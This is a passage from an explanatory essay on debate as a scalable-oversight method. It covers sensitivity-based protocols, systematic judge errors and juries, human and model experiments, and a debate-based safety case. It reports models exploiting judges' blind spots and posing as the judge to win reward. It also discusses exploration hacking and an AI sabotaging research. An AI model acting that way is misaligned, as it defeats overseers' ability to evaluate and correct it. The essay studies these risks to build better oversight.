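2. Bob calculates how sensitive the main answer is to errors in the others. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, Alice loses.
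3. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the sub-claim they have reached.

In their main example, an AI system has written a research paper in the social sciences, and Alice defends one of its statistical assumptions. Everyone agrees to accept the assumption if most published papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice says that two thirds of them meet both conditions. If at most half do, she must have misreported at least one sixth of all the papers (2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6), and these are all among the two thirds she counts as support. So if Bob picks one of her supporting papers at random, he finds a lie with probability at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. The sensitivity is the inverse of 1/4, which is 4.

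If Alice instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single misreported paper can reverse the result. Bob would have only a 1 in 50 chance of picking it, so the sensitivity is 50. With a limit of 4, Alice loses at once, even if all 50 papers do support the assumption.

The general measure is *fractional block sensitivity*, which Li and colleagues take from the study of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims with the property that if Alice's answers to all of them were reversed, her main answer would be reversed too. When she relies on 50 of 99 papers, each supporting paper is a sensitive block by itself. When she relies on 66 of 99, it takes 17 supporting papers to make one. Now give each sensitive block B a weight w(B), and make the total as large as possible without loading any sub-claim with more than 1:

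The linear program maximises the sum of the weights w(B) over all sensitive blocks B. Each weight must be at least 0, and for each sub-claim i, the weights of the blocks that contain i must add up to at most 1.

The 50 single-paper blocks do not overlap, so each can have a weight of 1, for a total of 50. The blocks of 17 overlap heavily, and their total weight cannot exceed 66/17, or about 3.9. (It would be exactly 4 if fractions of a paper were allowed.) If an answer requires all n of its sub-claims to be true, the sensitivity is n.

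This is another form of the ρ in prover-estimator debate. Suppose Bob is allowed to get each sub-claim wrong with probability at most ε, and wants to make the main answer wrong as often as possible. He has to divide his errors among the sensitive blocks, and the highest probability of a wrong main answer he can achieve is ε times the total above.

Like every linear program, this one has a twin, called its dual, with the same solution. The dual gives a weight t(i) to each sub-claim:

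Each sub-claim i has a weight t(i) ≥ 0. The weights are chosen to make their total as small as possible, while the weights of the sub-claims in each sensitive block B must add up to at least 1.

Bob picks each sub-claim with a probability proportional to its weight. With 66 supporting papers out of 99, each supporting paper has a weight of 1/17 and the others have a weight of 0, so he is equally likely to pick any of the 66.

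If Alice's main answer is false, the correct answers to her sub-claims would reverse it, so the sub-claims she answered wrongly form a sensitive block. The weights in that block add up to at least 1, and all the weights add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks one of her wrong answers with probability at least 1/ρ. She then has to defend another false answer, and the same reasoning applies. After d rounds, the person catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

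With three rounds, 99 sub-claims in each and a sensitivity of 4, a lying Alice has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of losing each debate. An honest Alice wins every time, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject her answer if she loses even once. Repeating it 293 times is enough to catch a liar with 99% probability. This requires up to 293 human judgments and 297 answers from Alice per debate, or about 87,000 answers in total. Doubly-efficient debate would need only one human judgment, but Alice would have to write out the complete tree of sub-claims, which has 99³ = 970,299 endpoints.

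The protocol saves no work in the ledger game. Alice needs both of her subtotals to be right, so the sensitivity is 2 in every round. Over ten rounds this multiplies to 2¹⁰ = 1,024, the number of lines in the ledger. If Bob can add up the lines, he should go straight to the false half.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Prover-estimator debate guarantees that in equilibrium Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly, but the exceptions could include the questions that matter most. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds for each question separately. If Alice's answer to a particular question is false, enough repetitions will almost certainly expose it.

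The equilibria also differ. In prover-estimator debate, the strategy Bob uses to limit a liar's reward depends on that liar's strategy, which is why the theorem needs Alice to commit first. In the newer protocol, Bob samples the same way whoever he faces, and Li and colleagues call honesty a dominant strategy for both sides. This is only approximately true for Bob. If he knew which sub-claim was false, he would do better in a single debate by picking it, but he would gain very little once the debate had been repeated enough, because sampling would then win almost every time.

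Bob needs to understand how the main answer depends on the sub-claims, but he needs no opinion about the sub-claims themselves. An ordinary program could in principle play his part, though a complicated rule might require a lot of computation, since 99 sub-claims have about 10³⁰ possible blocks. A second debater may therefore be unnecessary, and *How to Avoid Debate* does without one in a similar case. If the result of a computation stays the same whenever a small fraction of the human answers in it are wrong, a judge can supervise a single prover by spot-checking some of those answers. Li and colleagues point out that this condition is a special case of low sensitivity, in which the sampling is even. Their protocol is more flexible, because Alice can choose her sub-claims as the debate proceeds, while the single prover needs a computation fixed beforehand.

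### Why fragile arguments are expensive to check

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can handle fragile arguments efficiently if it treats human judgment as a black box, meaning that the only way to learn what people would say about a question is to ask them.

Merging the judge with an honest Bob into a single checker makes the task as easy as possible. The checker sees Alice's whole tree of sub-claims, can talk to her as much as it likes, and can choose each question it asks people based on earlier answers. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then for any checker that asks people m questions, another possible set of human answers reverses the correct verdict but changes the checker's probability of accepting by at most m/ρ^d.

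For example, if a conclusion needs 99 facts to be true and the checker asks about ten of them in each run, at least one fact comes up in no more than 10 out of 99 runs. If that fact is false, so is the conclusion, but the checker will usually miss the error.

A checker that is right 90% of the time in both situations must ask at least 0.8 × ρ^d questions, where ρ is the sensitivity and d is the number of rounds. For three rounds with a sensitivity of 4, that is 52 questions. If every split instead needs all of its 99 sub-claims, the minimum is about 776,000. The bound applies to every tree, not just the hardest ones, and the protocol achieves it to within a modest factor. The bound assumes that the questions at the ends of the tree are all different, because if they were all the same, one answer would settle everything.

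The black-box assumption is stronger than it may look. It allows the answer to one question to be completely unrelated to the answers to all the others, whereas a person who rejects one paper because of its sampling method will probably reject the next paper that uses it. *How to Avoid Debate* shows how much structure can help in an extreme case. If the answers to all possible questions follow a polynomial of low degree, a judge needs to ask only one question, even about a fragile computation. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a prover who misstates one answer has to misstate nearly all of them, and a random check will catch it. (The method uses cryptography, so it is secure only against provers with limited computing power.)

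Nobody has shown that human judgment has any such structure. Li and colleagues think it implausible that methods of this kind would carry over, because they would more or less require reading the code that produces people's judgments. They leave open whether a weaker assumption might help, or whether Bob could exploit the limits on Alice's computing power, which is close to what Barnes hoped for.

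### True claims with only fragile support

Li and colleagues argue that excluding fragile arguments is natural when the evidence consists of fuzzy human judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the same point about scientific meta-analyses, in which researchers often leave out one study at a time to check whether the conclusion still holds. If people judge each sub-claim correctly 99% of the time and their errors are independent, they judge every one of 99 sub-claims correctly only 37% of the time. An argument that needs all 99 judgments to be right is therefore a poor reason to believe its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true.

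The defence is weaker where each step of an argument can be made certain. A mathematical proof is as fragile as an argument can be, yet people rightly trust proofs. If Alice writes her proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, the debate doesn't have to establish that the steps are correct. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what she says it means.

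Many other truths depend on every part being right and have no such checker. A program is secure only if none of its functions has a hole an attacker can use. A plan may work only if each of its stages does. Barnes and Christiano already believed in 2020 that many important decisions have no supporting argument that is either small or robust enough to verify by sampling.

Adding evidence for each part of an argument does not necessarily make it less fragile. Suppose a program has 100 functions, and Alice offers five tests for each, with the majority deciding whether that function is safe. Errors in three tests of any one function are enough to reverse the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity is 100 × 5/3, or about 167, which is higher than the 100 she started with. Majority voting protects against isolated errors, but fractional block sensitivity also counts groups of errors that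 occur together. Alice would need a different kind of argument to lower this measure, such as several independent reasons to think that the program as a whole is secure.

Fragile truths can also give Alice a reason to lie. Suppose exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the statistical assumption, the limit on sensitivity is 4, and a person judges the one paper that Bob picks. If Alice reports the vote accurately, she is certain to lose. If she says that 66 papers support the assumption, she misreports 16, and Bob catches her 24% of the time. If she gives the false answer and says that 66 papers do not support it, she misreports 17, and Bob catches her 26% of the time. Her best strategy is to give the right answer but exaggerate its support, and giving the wrong answer is almost as good for her.

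Repeating the check 20 times would catch either exaggeration more than 99% of the time. But then Alice loses whatever she says, so she has no more reason to say "yes" than "no". The rules need to let her report a close vote without losing, much as Irving and colleagues proposed rewarding a debater who shows that a question cannot be settled within the limit.

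## Judges who make mistakes

Most of the protocols described so far end with the judge answering one small question, such as whether a certain paper supports an assumption or what number is on a certain line. Even a judge who gets 99.9% of such questions right may not be accurate enough, because the debaters usually choose the question, and one of them may gain by choosing a question that the judge gets wrong.

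### One misread line

Suppose the ledger's 1,024 lines add up to 50,000, and line 300 is 40. The ink on that line is smudged, so the judge always reads it as 90. The judge reads all the other lines correctly, so the error rate is less than 0.1%.

Alice claims a total of 50,050. In every round she adds the extra 50 to the subtotal for the half that contains line 300 and states the other subtotal correctly. If Bob disputes a correct subtotal, the debate ends on a line where Alice's number is right, and she wins. If he always disputes the false subtotal, the debate ends on line 300. Alice says that line holds 90, and she wins because the judge misreads it as 90.

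Alice loses if she claims the true total, 50,000. At each step, Bob disputes the half that contains line 300, until Alice says that the line holds 40. The judge misreads it as 90 and rewards Bob. A single misread line therefore makes the verdict wrong in every well-played debate about the total. If the rules picked the last line at random, an honest Alice would lose only one debate in 1,024, but the judge would catch a liar whose whole error was in one line just as rarely.

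In one sense the game still works as designed, because Alice wins with the total that the judge would have reached by reading every line. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses such as doubly-efficient debate define correctness by human judgment. By that standard 50,050 is the right answer, but a designer who wants to know what the shop really sold needs a different standard.

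*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, describes the general problem. Suppose people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions. That fraction could be measured over the questions people normally face or over the questions skilled debaters end up asking them, and the two sets may be very different. Debaters might steer towards strange questions, almost all of them from the small fraction that people get wrong. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't guarantee a low error rate in debates.

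The post proposes a rule that requires Alice's argument to hold up despite such errors. Before the debate, Bob chooses a test that marks at most a fraction ε of the questions as unreliable. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob can replace the judge's answer with any answer he likes. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that no such set of errors would overturn.

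Suppose that in the ledger game Bob may mark one line and rewrite it. Alice can then no longer defend a total of exactly 50,000. But if every line must hold an amount between 0 and 1,000, she can defend the claim that the total is between 49,000 and 51,000 by stating every other line exactly and allowing the full range for the marked one. As in the protocol of Li and colleagues, the drawback is that arguments that a few errors would overturn no longer win.

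A test that covers every possible question is too large to write down, so the post represents it by a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff. The judge asks Cliff afresh about each question, and the designer uses a sample of questions to check that Cliff does not reject too many. Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance, which could be very hard.

A reader also objected that Bob can use his whole allowance on the few questions that matter to the dispute. If ε is a fraction of all the ledger lines in the world, for example, he can mark every line in this shop's ledger, and Alice can prove nothing. The reader also asked how anyone could measure ε for questions whose answers nobody can look up. One suggestion was to have larger and more expert teams spend more time on a sample of questions. Another was to raise ε until the debates stop being useful and then lower it a little, which makes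 the safety margin about as large as it can be while the debates remain useful.

### Errors that a jury can remove

Misreading a smudged line is a systematic error, since the judge will make it every time. Random errors are easier to deal with, because a majority vote reduces them. If five judges each err 20% of the time, independently of each other, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. Voting doesn't help if all five misread the same smudged line.

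Most real groups of judges make both shared and independent errors. Suppose all judges share a misconception that makes them wrong on 5% of questions, and each errs independently on about 16% of the rest. Each judge is still wrong about 20% of the time. A jury of five is wrong about 8% of the time, and adding more judges can't bring that below 5%. A debater who can move the dispute to a question covered by the misconception will win with a false answer, whatever the size of the jury.

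*SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, gives a formula for the effect of shared errors. If K judges each err with probability ε, and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, the variance of the jury's average error is

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

If judges' errors are uncorrelated, averaging five judges cuts the variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, averaging five cuts it only to three fifths, and adding more judges cannot cut it below half. The models in the study shared most of their mistakes. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, while the ten possible juries of three from the top five judges were right between 88.82% and 89.61% of the time.

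*Cognitive Science*, a UK AISI research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the causes of systematic error in human supervision. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) argue that such errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates, in which each round takes up a part of the previous claim. They call for solutions to this "judge hacking", such as juries. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises their argument and reports that the jury solution depends on having diverse jurors. If the jurors share a bias, neither a majority vote nor a larger panel will help.

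Voudouris and colleagues also want judges to be reliable on every claim that debaters can reach, not just on average. A diverse jury makes it less likely that there is a question most jurors get wrong, but it cannot rule this out, and debaters need only one such question. It is also unclear how jurors should combine their views, so Voudouris and colleagues leave open how much weight to give to confidence, whether jurors should talk to each other, and whether people and models should serve on the same jury.

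### Checks by someone who may slip

A different defence is to let the judge choose the questions. Zhang and colleagues analyse a conversation in which one model makes a claim and a person checks parts of it, with no opponent. In their main example, the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser draws one requirement at random, such as that Lee's two sessions must not overlap. The model has to point to the relevant entries, and the organiser compares them with the original records.

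Two numbers describe each check. The number q is the highest probability with which a false claim can pass if the person makes no mistake, whatever the model says. The number c is the lowest probability with which the person carries out the check correctly. In the worst case every botched check passes, so a false claim passes with probability at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The person keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. They reject the claim if any check fails, and accept it only once the score reaches 1/δ. The probability of ever accepting a false claim is then at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers to everything that has happened. This is because the score of a false claim does not rise on average from one check to the next. If a score like this starts at 1 and never goes negative, it reaches 20 with probability at most 1/20.

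Suppose any false claim fails a check at least half the time, as in a standard randomised test of whether someone has multiplied two large tables of numbers correctly. Then q is 0.5. If c is 0.95, q̄ is 0.525, and requiring five passes is enough to keep false acceptances at or below 5%. But a true claim must also pass all five checks, and a single mistake by the person may cause it to be rejected. Even if the model always answers properly, the guaranteed chance of acceptance is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If c is 0.8, six passes are needed, and the guaranteed chance falls to 26%.

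The conference schedule is a less favourable case. If it has 20 requirements and breaks just one, a random check has a 1 in 20 chance of exposing the conflict. An organiser who never makes mistakes would need 59 random checks for the same assurance, so it would be better to check all 20 requirements once. Random checks save work only if a false claim has to be false in many places, a condition Li and colleagues impose by banning fragile arguments.

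The person may also follow up suspicions, as long as each round has a fixed chance of being a random check instead. In the example with the tables, a chance of one half raises the number of passes needed from five to 12.

Because the person draws questions at random, the model cannot steer the review towards a question it prefers. But the theorem requires c to hold for every question and every response, so c is zero for an organiser who always misreads Lee's entries. No number of checks will then expose a conflict in those entries. The analysis therefore covers occasional mistakes but not systematic ones.

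Designers must also justify the value of c for each application, and it may be lower than they hope. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. Verdicts on single steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Their own simulations had no human participants. A second model checked the answers, and those it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for only some pairs of models.

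### Hidden stories and visible problems

It takes experiments to find out whether debate helps real judges. Most of them compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model, the consultant, argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Some studies also have the judge answer alone.

Early results seemed to conflict. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard questions about long texts, but in 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy on questions from the same collection. Khan and colleagues reported similar gains with language models as debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and their human judges did better than their model judges under every protocol. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to mathematics, coding, logic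 and questions about images in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). They found that debate did not consistently beat the judge answering alone when the judge could see everything the debaters saw.

Differences in what the judge could see explain much of the disagreement. In the experiments by Michael and Khan, the debaters had read a science-fiction story that the judge had not, and they could support their claims with quotations that the judge knew to be genuine. Debaters cannot fake such quotations, just as they cannot fake the line that the judge reads in the ledger game. Almost any real passage is useful to a judge who knows nothing about the story, and an opponent can supply the passages that a liar leaves out. In a mathematics problem, the judge already has all the facts, so debate has to help the judge reason about them, which is harder. Access to quotations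 may also not be enough if the debaters have no room to answer each other, as in the short debates that Parrish studied.

Comparing debate with consultancy can also make debate look better than it is. Experimenters have often told the consultant to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who trusts the consultant completely is right only half the time. Zhang and colleagues note that many of the judges' errors in Michael's experiment arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. If a consultant chooses its own answer and is right 70% of the time, the same trusting judge is also right 70% of the time, so a protocol that beats the first kind of consultant might not beat the second.

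### 507 people and ten unfamiliar technologies

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues published a larger experiment in which nobody had a hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of life's usual molecules). For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements, each in three turns of at most 100 words. Judges picked a statement before and after the debate and rated their confidence each time.

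The team recruited judges so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Somebody who thinks that supersonic aircraft have never existed, for example, will tend to accept that American policy in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. The debaters did not know what the judges believed. These are the shares of correct answers for human judges:

| Protocol | Before | After |
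|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same topic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gain from debate in the top row is statistically significant, as are the gains under both kinds of voting. But judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would also have raised their accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%. With roughly a hundred people in each condition, chance could explain the remaining 7.6 points and the nine-point gap between debate and consultancy afterwards. The experiment is good evidence that debate moved people away from false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it made them reliable.

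The weighted vote gave the highest accuracy of any protocol with human judges, but the gain from voting was smaller than it looks in the table. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes from judgments they had already collected. Individuals from much the same set of judges were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate, so combining their answers added one to four points. Letting people discuss the debate in small groups did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

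Confidence was more useful. Accuracy rose to 74% when the team kept only the judgments in which people had rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A designer could ignore hesitant verdicts, but many debates would then have no verdict.

Model judges became more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could add little.

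Carro and colleagues therefore also instructed the judge models to hold a true or a false belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, debate mostly reinforced the assigned belief, raising accuracy from 91.4% to 93.4% for judges given the true belief and lowering it from 13.1% to 8.1% for those given the false one. Consultancy brought the two groups closer together, to 75% and 21%, as one would expect if judges give way to whichever side the consultant defends. The models were told both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons, so some of these results may reflect how a model balances the two instructions.

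The results from the model juries support the warning about shared bias. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 reached 53.8% accuracy by voting, and any improvement with seven copies was within chance variation. By design, half of these panels started with a majority that held the false belief, so their votes could succeed only if the debate changed minds. When the judges discussed the case, those in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and those in the majority 8.2%. When the rules required a consensus, the minority changed 53.8% of the time and the majority 5.1%, and accuracy fell.

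Discussion raised scores from 58.3% to 64.3% for panels of seven judges drawn from five models and given different personas, but lowered them from 50.9% to 48.1% for panels of seven copies of the same model. Because the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, the experiment can't show which kind of diversity mattered.

### When the critic knows more than the judge

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge new information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) identify a more specific condition in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They gave a strong model a programming problem or a logic puzzle. A critic, another instance of the same model, saw the solution and said whether it agreed. After some rebuttals, a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the consultancy version, the first model chose and defended its own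 answer with no critic, so the comparison was not distorted by requiring consultants to defend falsehoods.

The team scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, so a judge can't score well by approving every solution. In one setting, a judge that did so would be right 60.8% of the time but score only 0.378.

Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and made no real difference for the other two. It helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked the critic's objection. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the objection without testing it. The pairs that benefited were also the most capable, so with only five pairs, the team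 could not fully separate the effects of these conditions from those of general ability.

Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions. For instance, the critic could point to an input on which a program fails, and the judge could try it. Rebuttals made no measurable difference, since a solution followed by one critique did as well as a full debate. This fits poorly with theories that rely on later rounds to narrow a dispute, though these problems may have been simple enough for a critic to name the flaw at once.

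Elasky and colleagues later added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, where debate beat full consultancy for two of three pairs. For one of those two, the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution and no speeches (0.750, against 0.746 with debate), so debate came out ahead only because the consultant's speeches had made the judge worse.

The update also reports that, in the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (the share of cases it labelled correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Part of this gap arises because critics are wrong more often on hard problems, but Elasky and colleagues think the judge was probably simply agreeing with the critic much of the time, although it was instructed to check for itself.

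A judge can safely rubber-stamp the critic's view as long as the critic is usually right and has no reason to mislead. These critics could agree with a correct solution, and nobody had trained them to win. A commenter who had worked on zero-sum debate objected that this was not adversarial debate and sounded more like an elaborate grading procedure. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their game was not adversarial and said they wanted to test both kinds of game under training. Their results show when a second opinion is worth having, but not what would happen if the critic gained by talking the judge out of a correct verdict.

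### Debaters who did not look for the smudge

Suppose an experimenter tests the ledger game with debaters who don't know that the judge misreads line 300. If Alice has to defend a false total, she hides her error in an arbitrary line, and Bob leads the judge to it. If she defends the true total, she loses only if Bob happens to end on line 300. The right side would win almost every time, and the experimenter might conclude that the rules were sound. But under the same rules, debaters who knew about the misreading could make the wrong side win every time.

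Experiments with untrained debaters measure only how the rules perform against ordinary arguments, written by models that nobody has rewarded for finding a judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues say that their results concern average performance and do not establish robustness against the worst claims that debaters could reach. Khan's team went a little further by generating 16 drafts of each argument and choosing the most persuasive. This made judges more accurate, which suggests that a little selection can help truthful answers win, but 16 drafts is a very limited search.

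Assigning sides also limits the conclusions. If the true statement wins 57.6% of the time on average, it may win nearly always on some questions and nearly never on others. A debater free to choose its answer would tell the truth on the first kind and lie on the second, and the average does not show how common each kind is. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* for directly measuring how far a protocol favours truth-telling over deception. This measure is more useful to a designer than the judge's accuracy, because rewards determine what debaters learn to say.

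A poor experimental result does not refute the theorems either. The PSPACE theorem assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and that the debaters are far better than the judge at the task. These conditions were not met when Elasky's critics were no better than the judge, or when small models failed to follow an argument.

*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports what happened when the players did search hard in a new version of the digit game. A weak image classifier sees only four of a picture's 36 squares, and a computer search picks the squares that will best persuade it. The experimenters could weaken the search step by step until it picked squares at random. In consultancy, one player makes a claim about what the picture shows and picks all four squares. In debate, an opponent picks some of them.

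When the judge was a classifier trained only on random squares, a stronger search made consultants less truthful. The share of correct answers they gave fell by between 3.1% and 22.8% on the six sets of pictures, while debaters stayed about as truthful as before. An opponent therefore kept the judge's errors from being exploited. But debate beat a consultant who picked squares at random by at most 2.9%, so the opponent told the judge little that random squares would not have shown.

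The experimenters then trained classifiers as judges on the evidence that each protocol produced, so that the judges could learn how the players selected it. With this training, consultancy caught up with debate. Among judges who saw only the squares, the consultancy judge was right about handwritten digits 95.8% of the time and the best debate judge 92.3%. Much of debate's advantage in this game had come from the earlier judge treating the evidence as if nobody had chosen it.

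We can't safely expect the same figures from arguments in words, because people cannot retrain themselves on thousands of debates with known answers, and their blind spots differ from a classifier's. But in the game, the same judge looks reliable against a weak search and unreliable against a strong one, and training is also a search for whatever wins. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes hacking the judge as the default outcome of debate training unless the designer restricts the players.

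## Whether training leads debaters to the truthful strategy

Training rewards a debater only for strategies it tries, so it may never come close to a truthful equilibrium even if one exists. In the ledger game, an untrained Bob who picks halves at random may catch a lying Alice only once in 1,024 debates. She then wins 99.9% of her debates by lying and would win 100% by telling the truth, so she has very little reason to change. Bob also gains almost nothing from his first improvement. If he learns to pick the right half in the first round but still guesses in the other nine, he wins one debate in 512.

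### What a developer would have to show

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work out what a developer would need to prove before relying on debate training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. Theirs concerns an AI system that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage it by producing false results. The system works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, hands over something like a research paper, and then the company resets the datacentre. The developer has to establish four claims:

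1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium of the game.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. That fraction stays small while the system is in use.
4. A system that is wrong so rarely cannot cause unacceptable harm.

Most theorems about debate concern claim 2. For claim 3, Buhl and colleagues propose continuing debate training during deployment. Claim 4 depends on how many bad actions sabotage would require. If the system takes 1,000 actions in a run and 1% are bad, the developer should expect about ten bad actions, and must show that even ten well-chosen ones would not be enough for sabotage.

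Claim 1, which is about training, has three parts. A pair of models with realistic computing power must be able to play the equilibrium. Training must have converged, which a developer can check by seeing whether further training still improves the debaters. And it must have converged to a global equilibrium rather than a local one, where no small change of strategy would help but a large one might.

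The third part is the hardest. Buhl and colleagues note that Stackelberg equilibria are easy to compute in games small enough to write out as a table, which they offer as weak evidence that training could find the equilibrium. A debate in ordinary language is far too large to write out this way. They also have no good evidence that training won't get stuck on worse strategies.

They worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying strategies that would earn a high reward, so training never reinforces those strategies. Suppose Alice hides all her errors in the second half of every range, and Bob never disputes a second half. Training might look finished because Bob's results have stopped improving, even though he would win far more often if he disputed the second halves. If both debaters are copies of a model that prefers to keep lying, Bob may be avoiding the second halves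 on purpose.

Buhl and colleagues therefore want an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the models are not passing up large rewards. They say nobody knows how to get a robust one. They suggest, among other things, freezing Alice and training Bob further against her. If her reward hardly falls, that is some evidence against exploration hacking. Brown, Kirch and colleagues have since found that training recovered correct answers more slowly with weaker judges and with longer debates, which suggests that debate may make such guarantees harder to get.

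An exploration guarantee also helps little if the judge is wrong. If the judge misreads line 300 of the ledger, the debater who explores most thoroughly is the most likely to discover that mistake. Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument is not strong with current techniques.

### The first gains from training

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to show that training debaters could help a judge. They trained Llama3-8B, a small open model, to debate questions about stories hidden from the judge, as in the experiments by Michael and Khan. One copy defended the right answer and another the most tempting wrong one. The reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points,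 while training a lone consultant to persuade the same judge brought no such improvement.

Most of debate's lead over a single consultant disappeared when the judge read side-by-side speeches from two consultants who had not seen each other's, so much of debate's advantage came from hearing both sides. But the judge's accuracy with paired consultants did not rise as the consultants became more persuasive.

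Arnesen and colleagues assigned the debaters their answers, so their experiment doesn't show whether training leads a debater to choose the truthful one. The four-point gain in judge accuracy shows only that judges could tell the sides apart more easily when the debaters were better.

### A solver and a critic before a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), a team at Google DeepMind let a debater choose its own answers to competition mathematics problems. Alice, a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash, solves a problem, and Bob, the same model with a different prompt, criticises her solution. Both can first reason in private at any length. The judge is the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stays fixed during training. It votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. If six votes favour her, she gets a reward of 0.75 and Bob gets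 0.25.

The team compared this with two other ways of training Alice. In one, the judge saw her solution with no critique. In the other, she was rewarded for matching the correct answer, which gives a rough ceiling. In the two versions with a judge, the team used correct answers only to measure the results. These are the highest accuracies Alice reached on problems outside the training set:

| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy |
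|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who has read Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers, but that is only two percentage points. The team also overstates how certain the difference is by treating repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked. A method that stays near its peak is therefore much safer to use. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less reliable. With Bob, her accuracy stayed near its peak and the judge remained reliable for much longer. Some of this delay may reflect slower training, since the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and trained Alice on only half of each batch.

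Without an opponent, Alice also learned to insert comments in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. She did this in about 90% of her solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In the debate runs, Alice did not learn to impersonate the judge or Bob, though she still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

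Models may learn tricks readily because a trick like posing as the judge can work on any problem, while a piece of mathematics helps with only a few. Every problem therefore gives the model another chance to learn the trick. The experiment supports this explanation. Models trained on the judge's approval won nearly as much of it on new problems as on familiar ones, but the model trained on correct answers did noticeably worse on new problems. Without safeguards, models may learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses more easily than they learn to answer correctly.

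Bob's behaviour shows how little an instruction to be honest is worth when the reward points the other way. One version of his prompt called him an "Honest Broker" and told him to confirm correct solutions. Another told him to present the strongest case against Alice. He often conceded early in training but rarely did later, and both prompts led to the same nitpicking. For Alice, the reward had the opposite effect. The team told her to give wrong answers, and training taught her to ignore this and solve the problems, because solving them was the easier way to win. (An instruction in a prompt is a mild test, as the team says, and a model that had acquired a goal of deceiving people might be harder to correct.)

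The team also matched each debater against opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Both debaters improved at first, roughly stopped improving after about 40% of training, and showed no clear sign of cycling through the same strategies. This is good evidence for the second part of Buhl and colleagues' claim 1, but much weaker evidence for the third, because opponents from nearby stages of one training run are unlikely to use a strategy that the run never discovered.

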